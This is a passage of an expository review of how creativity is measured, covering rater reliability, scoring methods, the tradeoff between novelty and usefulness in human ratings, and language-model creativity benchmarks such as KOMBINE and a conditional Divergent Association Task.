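In *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, the reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.661. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 3 × 0.661 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.661) = 0.854 for the average of three raters, which matches the researchers' own result. Studies with Amabile's technique sometimes use 15 judges. With that many, a reliability of only 0.3 for each judge would become 0.87 for the panel's average, so the average would be dependable even though the judges would still disagree a good deal.

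High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that their ratings separate good ideas from ordinary ones. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from two trained raters whose agreement was 0.93, but 94% of the scores were 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement can also drop sharply when the task changes. Kershaw and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On a five-point originality scale, kappa was 0.70 for alarm clock designs but between 0.09 and 0.42 for litter collectors, even after several rounds of training.

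Once raters have scored the ideas, researchers have to combine the ratings into a score for the person. Top-two scoring averages the ratings of only the two ideas that the person picks as their best, so listing more ideas brings no direct advantage and a few dull ones don't lower the score. But it requires people to recognise their good ideas. In the cardboard box example, the person picks the measuring tool, rated 5, and the flowerpot, rated 3, so their score is 4. The two highest-rated ideas average 4.5.

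Snapshot scoring saves work by giving a person's whole list of ideas a single rating. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum compared it with top-two scoring, using lists of uses for a brick and a knife from 226 students. Top-two scoring took 9,672 ratings, because the raters scored every idea, while snapshot scoring took 1,356. Both scores rose with openness to experience, a personality trait that usually accompanies creativity, but personality explained 48% of the variation in top-two scores and only 16% in snapshot scores. Snapshots are good enough for a study in which creativity is a side issue, but they miss much of what top-two scoring picks up.

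Top-two scores tend to be less reliable than averages of all the ideas, because two ideas carry less information than a whole list. Forthmann, Karwowski and Beaty, in *Don't Throw the "Bad" Ideas Away!*, cite reliabilities of 0.59 to 0.79 for top-two scoring and 0.64 to 0.90 for averaging. They suggest ranking each person's ideas from best to worst and fitting a line through the scores, so that the weaker ideas help to estimate how good the best ones are. With this method, top-two scores could be more reliable than the ordinary average.

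### Two tests with one-word answers

The Remote Associates Test grew out of the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's theory that creative people connect distant ideas more easily. Each question gives three words, and the test-taker has to find a fourth that goes with all of them. In an example from *The impact of binaural beats on creativity*, the three words are "market", "star" and "hero", and the answer is "super". The score is the number of questions the test-taker solves.

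Critics say that this test measures convergent thinking, the ability to find the one correct answer. The test writer already knows the answer, so a correct response can't be new to everyone, though finding it may take an unusual connection. The three words work much like inclusion constraints, since a correct response must satisfy them all. The test is therefore closer to a measure of utility than of novelty.

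Results from other tests fit this view. *Creative Motivation and Self-Efficacy Moderate the Differences in Individual Creativity Performance* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.05 to 0.18 between divergent thinking scores and the CRRAT, another test with closed-ended problems. In *Divergent and convergent creativity relate to different aspects of semantic control* (2025), skill at matching weakly related words had a statistically significant association with performance on unusual uses but not on remote associates. This casts some doubt on whether the remote associates test measures remote associations, as it is supposed to, but an association that is significant for one test and not the other doesn't prove that the two tests differ.

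Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task to measure distant associations without a correct answer. People name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and software uses the first seven valid ones. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is 100 times their average semantic distance:

DAT = (100 ÷ 21) × Σ [1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)],

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors for the two words in a pair and the sum runs over all pairs. One participant named bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes and tree. After multiplication by 100, bag and shoes are only 50 apart, while feast and office are 92 apart. The 21 distances add up to 1,638, which gives a score of 78, about the average. Seven parts of the body scored 50, and hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin scored 95.

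The test takes about a minute and a half, and its scores are fairly stable. When 50 people took it twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was 0.73. Test scores correlated with originality on the Alternate Uses Task at 0.50 among 57 participants who had followed the instructions closely and used no special strategy, but at 0.32 in the full group of 141 and again in a second group. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because the test is normally given without this screening. In a large online study with a much shorter version of the Alternate Uses Task, the correlation was only 0.13.

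The Divergent Association Task doesn't measure whether the words are useful. Seven nouns drawn at random from a dictionary would probably score well, and people can raise their scores by choosing rare words. Still, high scorers gave slightly more appropriate answers when asked for a word that connects two others, such as "neck" for "giraffe" and "scarf". Their scores correlated with judges' ratings of appropriateness at 0.22 to 0.34. The test may therefore give some indication of a person's ability to produce suitable ideas.

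### Automated scoring

Software can also score the Alternate Uses Task by the semantic distance between the object and the suggested use. In an example from Domanti and colleagues, using a shovel to "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase" has a distance of 0.63. Common versions of this method ignore word order, so, as Olson and colleagues point out, using a pen to "record a break" gets the same score as using it to "break a record".

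Language models trained on human ratings do better than semantic distance. The developers of one such model, Ocsai, trained it on 27,217 answers from nine datasets. Domanti and colleagues cite a correlation with human ratings of up to 0.81 for Ocsai and 0.20 for semantic distance. *AI powered scoring for creative thinking*, a review of such systems, reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.85 across several kinds of verbal and visual task.

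These figures may not hold for new kinds of answers. Domanti and colleagues had Ocsai score 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork, almost three-quarters of them written by ChatGPT-4o and the rest by students. The correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for the students' answers and 0.28 overall. Part of the drop may come from the human ratings, since a scorer can't correlate strongly with ratings that barely vary.

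Length may also bias automated scores. Ocsai and two other automated scorers rated ChatGPT's answers as more original than the students', while human raters preferred the answers of the more creative students. The software no longer rated ChatGPT's answers higher when the researchers shortened each answer to its core idea. Arora and colleagues had also shortened the AI's answers in an earlier study, for example by cutting a long description of a shoe full of sand and pebbles to "Portable Zen Garden". Ocsai still rated the AI's answers higher, so length may not be the whole explanation.

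A trained model like Ocsai is consistent and cheap, but it predicts the scores human raters would give. Unlike a count of rare answers, it therefore isn't an independent check on their judgment.

### Whether the scores predict creative achievement

The best evidence that these tests measure something lasting comes from long follow-ups of people who took the Torrance tests. Warne and colleagues describe one in which fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration each correlated at 0.20 to 0.29 with personal achievements 50 years later. Intelligence scores had a slight negative correlation with those achievements. Squared, the creativity correlations mean that each score accounted for about 4% to 8% of the variation in achievement. That is notable for a short test taken so long before, but far too little to predict what a particular person will do.

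Other results are weaker. *Old or New?* (Silvia, Nusbaum and Beaty, 2015) found a correlation of 0.01 between the number of ideas that 143 students listed and the creative achievements they reported. This was a harder test than the 50-year study, because most of the students were about 19 and had had little time to achieve anything. Even so, the result doesn't support using fluency alone as a measure of creativity.

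It is also unclear whether the tests measure a single ability. Warne and colleagues gave people the Torrance tests and an intelligence test, and none of the statistical models they had specified in advance fitted the results well. The figural version may not measure any one thing. John Baer's *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution* argues that better scoring won't help much, because creativity isn't a general ability that carries over from one field to another. If Baer is right, the uses someone thinks of for a brick are a poor guide to the quality of their poems or scientific work. The long follow-ups are evidence against the strongest form of this view, but their correlations are modest, so creativity could still differ considerably between fields.

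### Why usefulness is harder to score

Warne and colleagues note that usefulness depends almost entirely on context, and a list of uses for a brick provides very little context because nobody in particular needs the brick and nobody tries out the ideas. Many researchers also tell participants not to worry about usefulness. For example, Silvia, Nusbaum and Beaty wrote in their instructions, "Your ideas do not have to be practical or realistic".

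| Method | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | calculated from a sample | pass mark for valid ideas |
| Top-two or snapshot rating | part of a creativity rating | usually not scored separately |
| Consensual assessment | judged by experts | judges can rate it separately |
| Remote Associates Test | not scored | correct or incorrect |
| Divergent Association Task | calculated from word vectors | not scored |
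| Ocsai | predicted originality rating | not scored separately |

Some researchers do ask raters to consider usefulness. In *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, raters considered how uncommon, remote, clever and appropriate an idea was, and appropriateness included whether it was practical. But they gave a single rating for all four, so an idea that scored 3 might have been ordinary and practical or strange and impractical.

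Semantic distance doesn't solve the problem either. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* describes a task in which people responded to a noun with a verb. Semantic distance's correlations with ratings of novelty and appropriateness were both close to 1 in absolute value. The two ratings therefore contain nearly the same information, whether they rise together or one falls as the other rises. A task like this gives people little chance to be novel and appropriate independently.

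Engineering offers a better model because a design usually has a specification. Kershaw and colleagues describe a popular set of measures that scores a design's novelty by how unusual its features are and its quality by how feasibly it meets its specifications. An unusual feature for an alarm clock, for example, is waking people with a mist of water. The two scores come from different information, so researchers can compare them.

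Researchers who rate usefulness separately still have to decide how to handle nonsensical ideas. Suppose raters give four sensible uses for a cardboard box novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and usefulness scores of 4, 5, 5 and 4. The correlation between novelty and usefulness is zero. If the raters also give "feed the box to your car" a 5 for novelty and a 1 for usefulness, the correlation becomes −0.67. Two studies of the same ideas could therefore disagree about whether novelty and usefulness conflict because one of them discarded the nonsense before rating.

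## Whether people rate novel ideas as less useful

When people rate the novelty and usefulness of ideas separately, they usually rate the more novel ideas as less useful. Some studies report a positive correlation, but they compare raters, or the people who had the ideas, rather than the ideas themselves. A negative correlation across ideas could mean that novel ideas really are less useful, or that people underestimate how useful they are.

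An idea can be both novel and useful. *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity* (Skurnik and Kenett, 2026) gives the example of someone who discovers that a close friend has behaved unethically at the company where they both work. Talking to the friend privately and working out a plan to prevent further misconduct is both novel and useful. Installing an advanced system to detect misconduct is novel but impractical. Reporting the friend to the employer is useful but common, and ignoring the problem is neither novel nor useful. If all four kinds of idea were equally frequent, novelty and usefulness would be uncorrelated. Skurnik and Kenett describe the negative correlation in earlier research as modest but consistent, and don't think it implies a fixed tradeoff.

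### The correlation across ideas

*Judgments of Originality and Appropriateness as Predictors of Creativity* (Runco and Charles, 1993) describes an early experiment in which 71 students sorted sets of ideas on cards by originality, by appropriateness and by creativity. The researchers had varied how many original and how many appropriate ideas each set contained. Sets with the most appropriate ideas got the lowest originality ratings, and sets with the most original ideas got the lowest appropriateness ratings. Because the researchers chose the mix in each set, this result is better evidence of how people perceive ideas than of which ideas they normally have.

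Later studies used ideas that people had produced on their own. *Evaluating Creativity* (Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya, 2022) cites negative correlations for answers to divergent thinking tests and for advertisements. *Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children's creative idea selection* (van Broekhoven, Belfi and Borghans, 2022) uses children's ideas for improving a toy elephant. Four teachers and three creativity researchers rated the ideas for originality and feasibility, and the two ratings correlated at −0.51. When other children rated ideas from the same collection, the correlation was −0.36.

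Hattori, Yamakawa and Miwa (2024), in *Moderating Effect of Novelty Seeking Trait on the Usefulness Undervaluation Bias*, report an even stronger correlation of −0.69 across 18 stationery products, but their choice of products almost guaranteed a negative result. For each of six categories, such as glue and notebooks, they used one product that was both novel and useful, one that was only novel and one that was only useful. They included none that was low on both. If each quality is scored as 1 (high) or 0 (low), this selection alone produces a correlation of −0.5. The selection suited their aim of finding out how a rater's personality affects the ratings, but it makes the −0.69 weak evidence about products in general.

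The task can also produce a negative correlation between novelty and usefulness. According to Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, *Creativity, Originality, and Appropriateness* (Runco, Illies and Eisenman, 2005) found that ideas for realistic problems were rated more useful, while ideas for unrealistic problems were rated more novel. A researcher who pools ideas from both kinds of problem may therefore find a negative correlation even if there is none within either kind.

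### Correlations across people and across raters

Lloyd-Cox and colleagues also recruited 121 people to rate 48 unusual uses for a table or a shoe and ten real proposals for reviving declining cities. They report a correlation of +0.49 between novelty and usefulness across raters, meaning that people who gave the ten proposals a high average score for novelty also tended to give them a high average for usefulness. This needn't contradict the negative correlations, because it doesn't show that the more novel proposals were rated more useful.

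An invented example shows how much this matters. Three people each think of two uses for an umbrella, and three raters score all six uses from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the novelty score, then the usefulness score.

| Use for an umbrella | Strict rater | Middle rater | Generous rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia: lampshade | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Mia: walking stick | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 |
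| Tom: sail for a boat | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 6, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Tom: sunshade | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 3, 6 | 2, 5 |
| Zoe: satellite dish | 5, 1 | 6, 2 | 7, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Zoe: hook for high shelves | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 2, 6 |
| **Average** | 2.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 3.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |

These ratings contain three different correlations between novelty and usefulness:

- Across the six ideas, using the averages in the last column, the correlation is −0.87, because each idea is good on one quality and poor on the other.
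- Across the three people who had the ideas, it is +1. Mia's two ideas average 3 for both qualities, Tom's average 3.5 and Zoe's average 4, so the person with the more novel ideas overall also has the more useful ones.
- Across the three raters, it is also +1, because a generous rater gives higher scores for everything.

Only the first of these correlations addresses the claim that more novel ideas tend to be less useful. The second could reflect skill or effort, and the third may show only how people use a rating scale.

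In real studies, the correlation between originality and usefulness across people ranges from positive to negative. *Stage 2 Registered Report: Personal factors and group creative outcomes* (Fillon, Girandola and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of group creativity, found a correlation of +0.47. This estimate rests on only two studies with 351 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.85, so the true value could be anything from very weak to very strong. In *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations* (Schweizer, Schmalenberger and colleagues, 2016), 48 students had eight seconds to think of things to do in each of 70 everyday situations, such as a power cut at dinner time. Students whose options were more original on average had less feasible options on average, with a correlation of −0.42.

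| Study | What the correlation compares | Second quality | Correlation with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattori and colleagues | 18 products | usefulness | −0.69 |
| van Broekhoven and colleagues, experts | ideas for a toy elephant | feasibility | −0.51 |
| van Broekhoven and colleagues, children | ideas for a toy elephant | feasibility | −0.36 |
| Schweizer and colleagues | 48 students | feasibility | −0.42 |
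| Fillon and colleagues | people in creative groups | usefulness | +0.47 |
| Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, object uses | 112 raters | usefulness | −0.09 |
| Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, city proposals | 111 raters | usefulness | +0.49 |

Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between feasibility and usefulness. For example, eating nothing during a power cut is feasible but of little use to a hungry person. Feasibility is also more likely than usefulness to conflict with novelty, because people often know that something is feasible from having seen it done.

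The −0.42 also concerns fairly small differences between students, which accounted for only about 8% of the variation in originality and 2% of the variation in feasibility. The situation had a clearer effect, since students' options were more original and less feasible in situations they found unfamiliar or unpleasant.

### How much each quality counts in a creativity rating

If raters mostly reward novelty, a single creativity rating is close to a novelty score, and a high average rating doesn't show that the ideas are useful.

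Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues (2015), in *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?*, collected answers to a verbal and a drawing task from 1,500 people, and 18 judges rated about 5,000 ideas. They used regression to estimate how much novelty and usefulness each contributed to the creativity ratings. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues give the weights as 0.75 to 0.81 for novelty and 0.26 to 0.32 for usefulness. A weight of 0.75 means that an idea one standard deviation more novel than another, but equally useful, has a predicted creativity rating 0.75 standard deviations higher.

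Usefulness predicted creativity only among highly novel ideas. Using a brick as a doorstop is useful, but hardly anyone would call it creative, even if it worked better. Diedrich and colleagues therefore call novelty the first criterion of creativity and usefulness the second. The finding partly supports Simonton's idea of multiplying the two scores. When they are multiplied, raising usefulness from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.54 to the score of an idea with a novelty of 0.9, but only 0.06 to that of an idea with a novelty of 0.1. But simple multiplication treats novelty and usefulness the same way, whereas the judges gave novelty far more weight.

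Runco and Charles found that only originality ratings were associated with creativity ratings. That could happen even if raters value usefulness. Suppose raters give novelty a weight of 0.78 and usefulness a weight of 0.29, and the two qualities have a correlation of −0.4. The simple correlation between usefulness and creativity is then 0.29 − 0.78 × 0.4, or about −0.02. Useful ideas get higher creativity ratings for being useful but lose about as much because they tend to be less novel. When originality and appropriateness rose together in the students' card sets, creativity ratings rose too.

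The weights also depend on the kind of idea. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues had participants rate novelty and usefulness before telling them they would also rate creativity, then estimated the weights separately for each participant.

| Ideas | Average weight of novelty | Average weight of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a table or a shoe | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Proposals for reviving cities | 0.38 | 0.24 |

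Usefulness counted for more when the ideas were real proposals than when they were new uses for a shoe. The figure of 0.08 for the shoe uses may be missing a minus sign, because a second analysis of the same ratings gave a weight of −0.11, and the researchers describe the relation as negative. Either way, raters gave the shoe uses hardly any credit for being useful. Among the less novel uses, they rated the more useful ones as less creative.

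The researchers attribute the difference to how relevant the ideas are to the real world. That is plausible, but the proposals were also two paragraphs long, while the object uses were short phrases. There were only ten proposals, so each participant's weights for them are rough estimates. The researchers also left out the five proposals that an earlier group of raters had disagreed about most.

Novelty usually counts for more in other studies too. Acar and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, had 776 people rate a mix of object uses and real products, and novelty was again more closely related to creativity than usefulness was. But there were only 12 ideas, all of which earlier raters had considered highly creative, so the study couldn't show how people judge ordinary ones. It also examined differences between raters rather than between ideas, and it didn't settle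 whether usefulness matters more for real products. In a study of scientific ideas, also cited by Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, raters considered novelty and usefulness equally important.

Raters also differ from each other. *Creative or Not?* describes an experiment in which 293 students made 17,806 quick decisions about whether uses for objects, such as using a book as a buoy, were creative. The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for "creative" or "not creative" builds up until it is strong enough for a decision. Both originality and utility affected how fast the evidence built up, but originality had the larger effect. Students who gave more weight to originality gave less to utility, so some may have ignored utility almost completely.

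Ratings also vary with the rater's personality and training. In the study by Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, people who scored higher on openness to experience gave novelty more weight when judging object uses, but usefulness more weight when judging city proposals. The correlations were small, at 0.23 and 0.20. *Variability of creativity judgments* (Caroff and Besançon, 2008) found that ratings of advertisements depended partly on the judges' own originality and on the instructions or training they had received.

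A negative weight for usefulness is therefore different from a negative correlation between novelty and usefulness. The weight describes what a rater means by "creative". A rater could ignore usefulness when judging creativity and still think the most novel ideas are the most useful.

### Choosing an idea to carry out

People who have to carry out an idea have more reason to care whether it works. Van Broekhoven and colleagues tested how this affects their choices in an experiment with 403 children aged 10 to 13 at Dutch primary schools. The children first rated 20 ideas for improving a toy elephant, such as making it bigger or having it spit fire. They rated feasibility by saying how easy each idea would be to build, and originality by estimating how many children out of ten would think of it.

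The researchers then randomly divided the children into two groups. They told one group that it would build the elephant ideas it chose, and the other that it would build toys for monkeys instead. Both groups had to pick the five most original elephant ideas and then the two most original of those five. Since all the children expected to build something, the groups differed mainly in whether they expected to build ideas from this list.

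On a five-point scale, children who expected to build their elephant ideas chose ones that were 1.16 points more feasible (about 1.03 standard deviations) and 0.43 points less original (about 0.38 standard deviations). Expert ratings of the chosen ideas gave similar results.

The easier ideas on the list tended to be less original, so children who chose easier ideas were likely to choose somewhat less original ones too. The researchers therefore estimated the effects of ease and originality together. The next table uses their figures to show how one extra point on each scale changed the odds that a child would choose an idea, with the other rating unchanged.

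| One extra point of | Children building other toys | Children building their chosen ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | odds × 0.62 | odds × 1.26 |
| Originality | odds × 1.20 | odds × 1.03 |

The children who were not going to build the ideas preferred the harder and more original ones, as one might expect from the instructions. Those who were going to build them preferred easier ideas and paid almost no attention to originality, although the researchers had asked them for the most original ideas. So their preference for easier ideas does not fully explain the low originality of their choices.

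This is good evidence for one form of the intervention claim, since telling children that they would have to build the ideas made their choices more feasible and less original. The children may still have had better options, because they chose from a fixed list that the researchers meant to include ideas that were both original and feasible. "Feasible" here means feasible for a child in a classroom with materials such as paper, glue, straws and foam balls, which aren't enough to build an elephant that spits fire. The children's choices may therefore have been sensible, though a toy factory with engineers might reasonably have chosen differently.

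Adults also seem to prefer safe ideas. Hattori and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Rietzschel and colleagues in which people who had to select the best idea picked ideas that seemed useful and feasible. In *Errors in Idea Evaluation*, Blair and Mumford (2007) asked undergraduates to evaluate ideas that a foundation might fund. Van Broekhoven and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that managers concerned with implementation prefer unoriginal ideas, even to ideas that are both original and useful. But the raters were students, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how managers choose.

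### Real conflict or biased judgment

A negative correlation between ratings of novelty and usefulness could mean that novel ideas tend to work less well, or that the ratings are biased because people underestimate how useful novel ideas are. To tell the difference, researchers need a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, or an experiment that changes the ratings without changing the ideas.

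Hattori and colleagues use the term "usefulness undervaluation bias" for the tendency to give novel products low usefulness scores. Their 211 raters scored a product about 0.27 standard deviations lower for usefulness for each standard deviation higher they scored it for novelty. But the researchers had no independent measure of how useful the products were. One of them had also invented six of the novel products to have low usefulness, and raters were right to give those products low scores.

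The effect was weaker in people who enjoy new experiences. The estimated drop was about 0.22 standard deviations for someone one standard deviation above average on this trait and 0.32 for someone one standard deviation below. The study doesn't show whose ratings are more accurate, and people who enjoy new experiences may overrate new products.

Hattori and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Benedek and colleagues in which people sorted ideas into creative, merely novel and merely useful ones. When they misjudged a creative idea, they most often called it merely novel, missing its usefulness. This can happen even if raters are right on average. Suppose ten very novel ideas look equally promising, but if somebody tried them all, two would earn a 7 for usefulness and eight would earn a 2. A rater who can't tell them apart should give each the average, 3. The two good ideas then get four points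 too few, and the eight bad ones get one point too many. These errors cancel out across all ten ideas, but anyone who looks only at the good ones will conclude that the rater is biased against novelty.

Experiments on familiarity come closer to demonstrating a bias, because the idea stays the same and only the rater's experience of it changes. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* (Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch, 2023) opens with an example from Bayer, where the chemist Felix Hoffman made two drugs within eleven days in 1897. The head of the laboratory, Heinrich Dreser, rejected the one later called Aspirin and chose the one later called Heroin. Dreser had worked with morphine derivatives similar to Heroin, and Greul and colleagues think that familiarity probably influenced his decision, though nobody can now establish his reasons.

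They first asked 210 employees of a large car manufacturer to rate ten ideas. Employees gave higher ratings to ideas they said were familiar, but people may also become familiar with ideas because the ideas are good. The employees then rated one randomly chosen idea again, and its average score rose from 2.59 to 3.57 out of 5. Without a control group, the researchers couldn't rule out causes other than familiarity, such as comparison with the ideas the employees had seen in between.

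Their third study dealt with this problem. Each of 283 students saw an idea about bicycles, spent a few minutes on unrelated tasks such as anagrams, and then rated either the same idea or a different one of similar quality. Those who had seen their idea before rated it about 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale. The ideas were assigned at random, so the earlier exposure must have caused the difference, apart from random error. A second look may also help people understand an idea, so the higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. The students rated the idea's overall value, including whether someone should implement it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect concerned usefulness.

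A rater's state of mind can also lower the rating of a novel idea. In *The bias against creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2011) ran two experiments in which they made some participants feel uncertain or want to avoid uncertainty. These participants showed a negative bias towards creativity compared with practicality, although, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Bias Against Creativity?*, their openly stated attitudes to creativity did not change. In the second experiment, participants also rated a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust its fabric's thickness and cool the foot. Earlier raters had found the idea highly creative, but participants made less tolerant of uncertainty rated it less creative.

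Everyone rated the same shoe, so these differences came from the raters. But the participants rated how creative the shoe was, and the studies of weights show that creativity ratings depend mostly on novelty. Mueller and colleagues may therefore have shown that uncertainty makes people see less novelty in an idea, less usefulness, or both. Licuanan (2007) argues for the first possibility, that people may underestimate how original a highly novel idea is and so reject it too early. If that happens often, ratings understate the novelty of the most novel ideas, which makes the correlation between rated novelty and rated usefulness harder to interpret.

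Many researchers say people reject novel ideas because they see them as risky, and assume that the novelty makes them seem so. Keith, Freier and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes an Idea Risky?*, tested this assumption in two studies in which people rated the novelty, usefulness and riskiness of ideas. In both studies, riskiness was more strongly related to usefulness than to novelty, and people tended to see ideas as riskier when they thought them less useful. In the second study, usefulness was also the best predictor of whether people would invest in a product or buy it.

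These are correlations, so people may call an idea risky because they already doubt that it is useful. Novelty could also increase perceived risk indirectly by making usefulness harder to judge. In that case, better information about how an idea works should help more than making it look less unusual. Hattori and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hunter and Cushenbery that supports this. In that study, more detailed sales pitches for novel products reduced uncertainty and helped the products win funding.

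## Benchmarks that score large language models on both novelty and utility

It is unclear from people's ratings whether novel ideas are less useful or only seem so. Benchmarks for language models may help answer this better, because software can collect thousands of answers and score novelty and utility separately. But several benchmarks calculate the two scores in ways that link them, so a correlation between them may be due more to the scoring method than to the answers.

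### From a radio to the Milky Way

KOMBINE, a 2026 benchmark from Schapiro and colleagues, replaces the meaningless codes of the graph task with 283 familiar things and ideas, such as bread, chess and black holes. Each problem gives the model two of these from different fields to connect.

In the association task, the model looks for chains of facts that lead from one to the other. Claude Opus 5 connected radio to the Milky Way in four steps:

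1. Radio aired the hit song "Vincent".
2. "Vincent" is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh.
3. Van Gogh painted *The Starry Night*.
4. The swirls in *The Starry Night* depict the Milky Way.

The chain gets three scores. Utility is 1 if another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classifies every step as factual, and 0 otherwise. Surprise is the average semantic distance between neighbours in the chain. If the four distances were 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, surprise would be 0.55. Originality measures how far the model's additions, such as the song and the painter, are from what all the models added for the same pair. Each addition's score is its average distance to the five nearest others in this pool, and the chain's originality is the average of those scores.

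The instructions for the utility test tell the judge to accept a relation that is plausible even if nobody can verify it directly, which helps the fourth step, an interpretation of a painting. But one false step fails the whole chain. If each step has a 90% chance of passing, a four-step chain passes 66% of the time and an eight-step chain 43%. Extra steps raised novelty in the graph task, but here they make failure more likely without adding surprise, because surprise is averaged over the steps.

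In the analogy task, the model finds two chains of facts with matching relations and uses them to invent something. For example, Claude Fable 5 matched a blue whale with a mattress. The whale's skin hosts barnacles that feed on plankton, and the mattress's cover hosts dust mites that feed on skin flakes. A vacuum cleaner removes dust mites, so the model invented a "whale groomer drone" that removes barnacles. An analogy passes if every fact is true and the relations match.

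In the blending task, the model looks for an abstract description that fits two things and builds a new concept on it. Given Adam Smith and bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 described independent agents whose local signals create order without central control, and called the new concept a "market colony". A blend passes if the description really fits both things.

Schapiro and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and 75 people recruited online. The models produced valid associations 59.0% of the time, valid analogies 53.4% and valid blends 43.4%, compared with 22.1%, 32.9% and 12.8% for people. The participants were not specialists, and skipped problems counted as failures, so their scores reflect patience as well as ability. In blending, the models had the most trouble finding the shared description. Once they had a valid one, they built a coherent concept 97.1%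 of the time.

### When a failed answer scores zero for everything

If an answer fails the utility test, KOMBINE also sets its surprise and originality to zero. This keeps nonsense from scoring well, but it makes a model's average surprise depend mostly on how often its answers are valid. Dividing that average by the share of valid answers gives the average surprise of the valid answers alone.

| Task | Who answered | Valid answers | Surprise score, out of 100 | Surprise of valid answers |
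|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | models | 59.0% | 39.2 | 66 |
| Association | people | 22.1% | 14.0 | 63 |
| Analogy | models | 53.4% | 40.8 | 76 |
| Analogy | people | 32.9% | 23.1 | 70 |
| Blending | models | 43.4% | 34.8 | 80 |
| Blending | people | 12.8% | 9.7 | 76 |

By the published scores, the models' associations look almost three times as surprising as people's. Among valid associations, the difference nearly disappears.

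The rule has the same effect on comparisons between models. Across the 35 models, the published scores for utility and surprise have a correlation of about 0.99 in every task, but after the division the correlation is about −0.3 for associations, +0.3 for analogies and +0.5 for blends. The published scores move in steps of one thirtieth, so each model apparently attempted only 30 analogies and 30 blends. The weakest model, Phi-4, had just two valid blends, so its average surprise could easily have been different. The three corrected correlations don't show a consistent tradeoff, but they are too rough to rule one out.

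KOMBINE's headline results also compare models rather than answers. A model that is good at finding distant connections may also be good at checking facts, even if its most distant connections fail most often. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to know how surprising the failed answers were, but the scoring rule replaces those scores with zeros. The headline results therefore can't test whether novelty reduces utility. *Universe of Thoughts* instead averages novelty and utility and reports feasibility separately, so an infeasible solution keeps its novelty score.

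### Originality and the other answers in the pool

Schapiro and colleagues also checked how often different models invented the same thing. They counted two inventions for the same problem as overlapping if at least two of their properties were nearly identical in meaning. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 combined opera and documentary film into a "testimony opera", and Gemini 3.7 Flash combined them into a "docu-opera". Both inventions used archival footage and had performers sing testimony.

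Of 2,070 inventions, 19.9% overlapped with another model's. The overlap rate was 37.3% for blends and 2.6% for analogies. The rate depends heavily on the definition of overlap, since 65.4% of inventions shared at least one property with another and 1.9% shared three. It also depends on the number of models, because each additional model adds another chance of a match.

Originality scores depend on the pool in the same way. Suppose an idea's five nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, so its originality, the mean of these distances, is 0.50. If a new model's output adds two ideas to the pool at distances of 0.05 and 0.10, the same idea's score falls to 0.30.

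This puts a model at a disadvantage if the pool includes many related models. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to produce overlapping inventions as models from different companies. At least ten of the 35 models were versions of Claude, while Phi-4 had no related models in the pool. A Claude model's originality score therefore depends partly on how many other Claude models the researchers included.

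The pool also makes it hard to compare people with models. Among valid blends, people's originality averages about 52 out of 100 and the models' about 38. But KOMBINE compares people's answers with other people's, and the human pool is smaller, with at most 375 blends against about 1,050 from the models. In a smaller pool, the five nearest neighbours tend to be farther away, which raises the originality score. People may well be more original when their blends are valid, but these scores don't establish it.

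Neither pool measures novelty against everything people already know. A connection that no other model mentioned could still appear in an encyclopedia.

### Different words that fit the same cue

The Divergent Association Task, which asks for unrelated nouns, has no utility score, so random nouns can score well on it. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) compared 15 language models with nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database, and the random nouns scored higher than every model. Schapiro and colleagues got a similar result with a simple program that chooses words by the distances between their vectors. The program scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1.

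Nakajima and colleagues therefore created a conditional version, in which the ten nouns must differ from each other but relate to a cue word. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Novelty is scored as in the original test, from the first seven valid words. Appropriateness is the average of

100 × [1 + cos(cue, word)]

over the same seven words, so unrelated words score about 100 and synonyms of the cue score close to 200.

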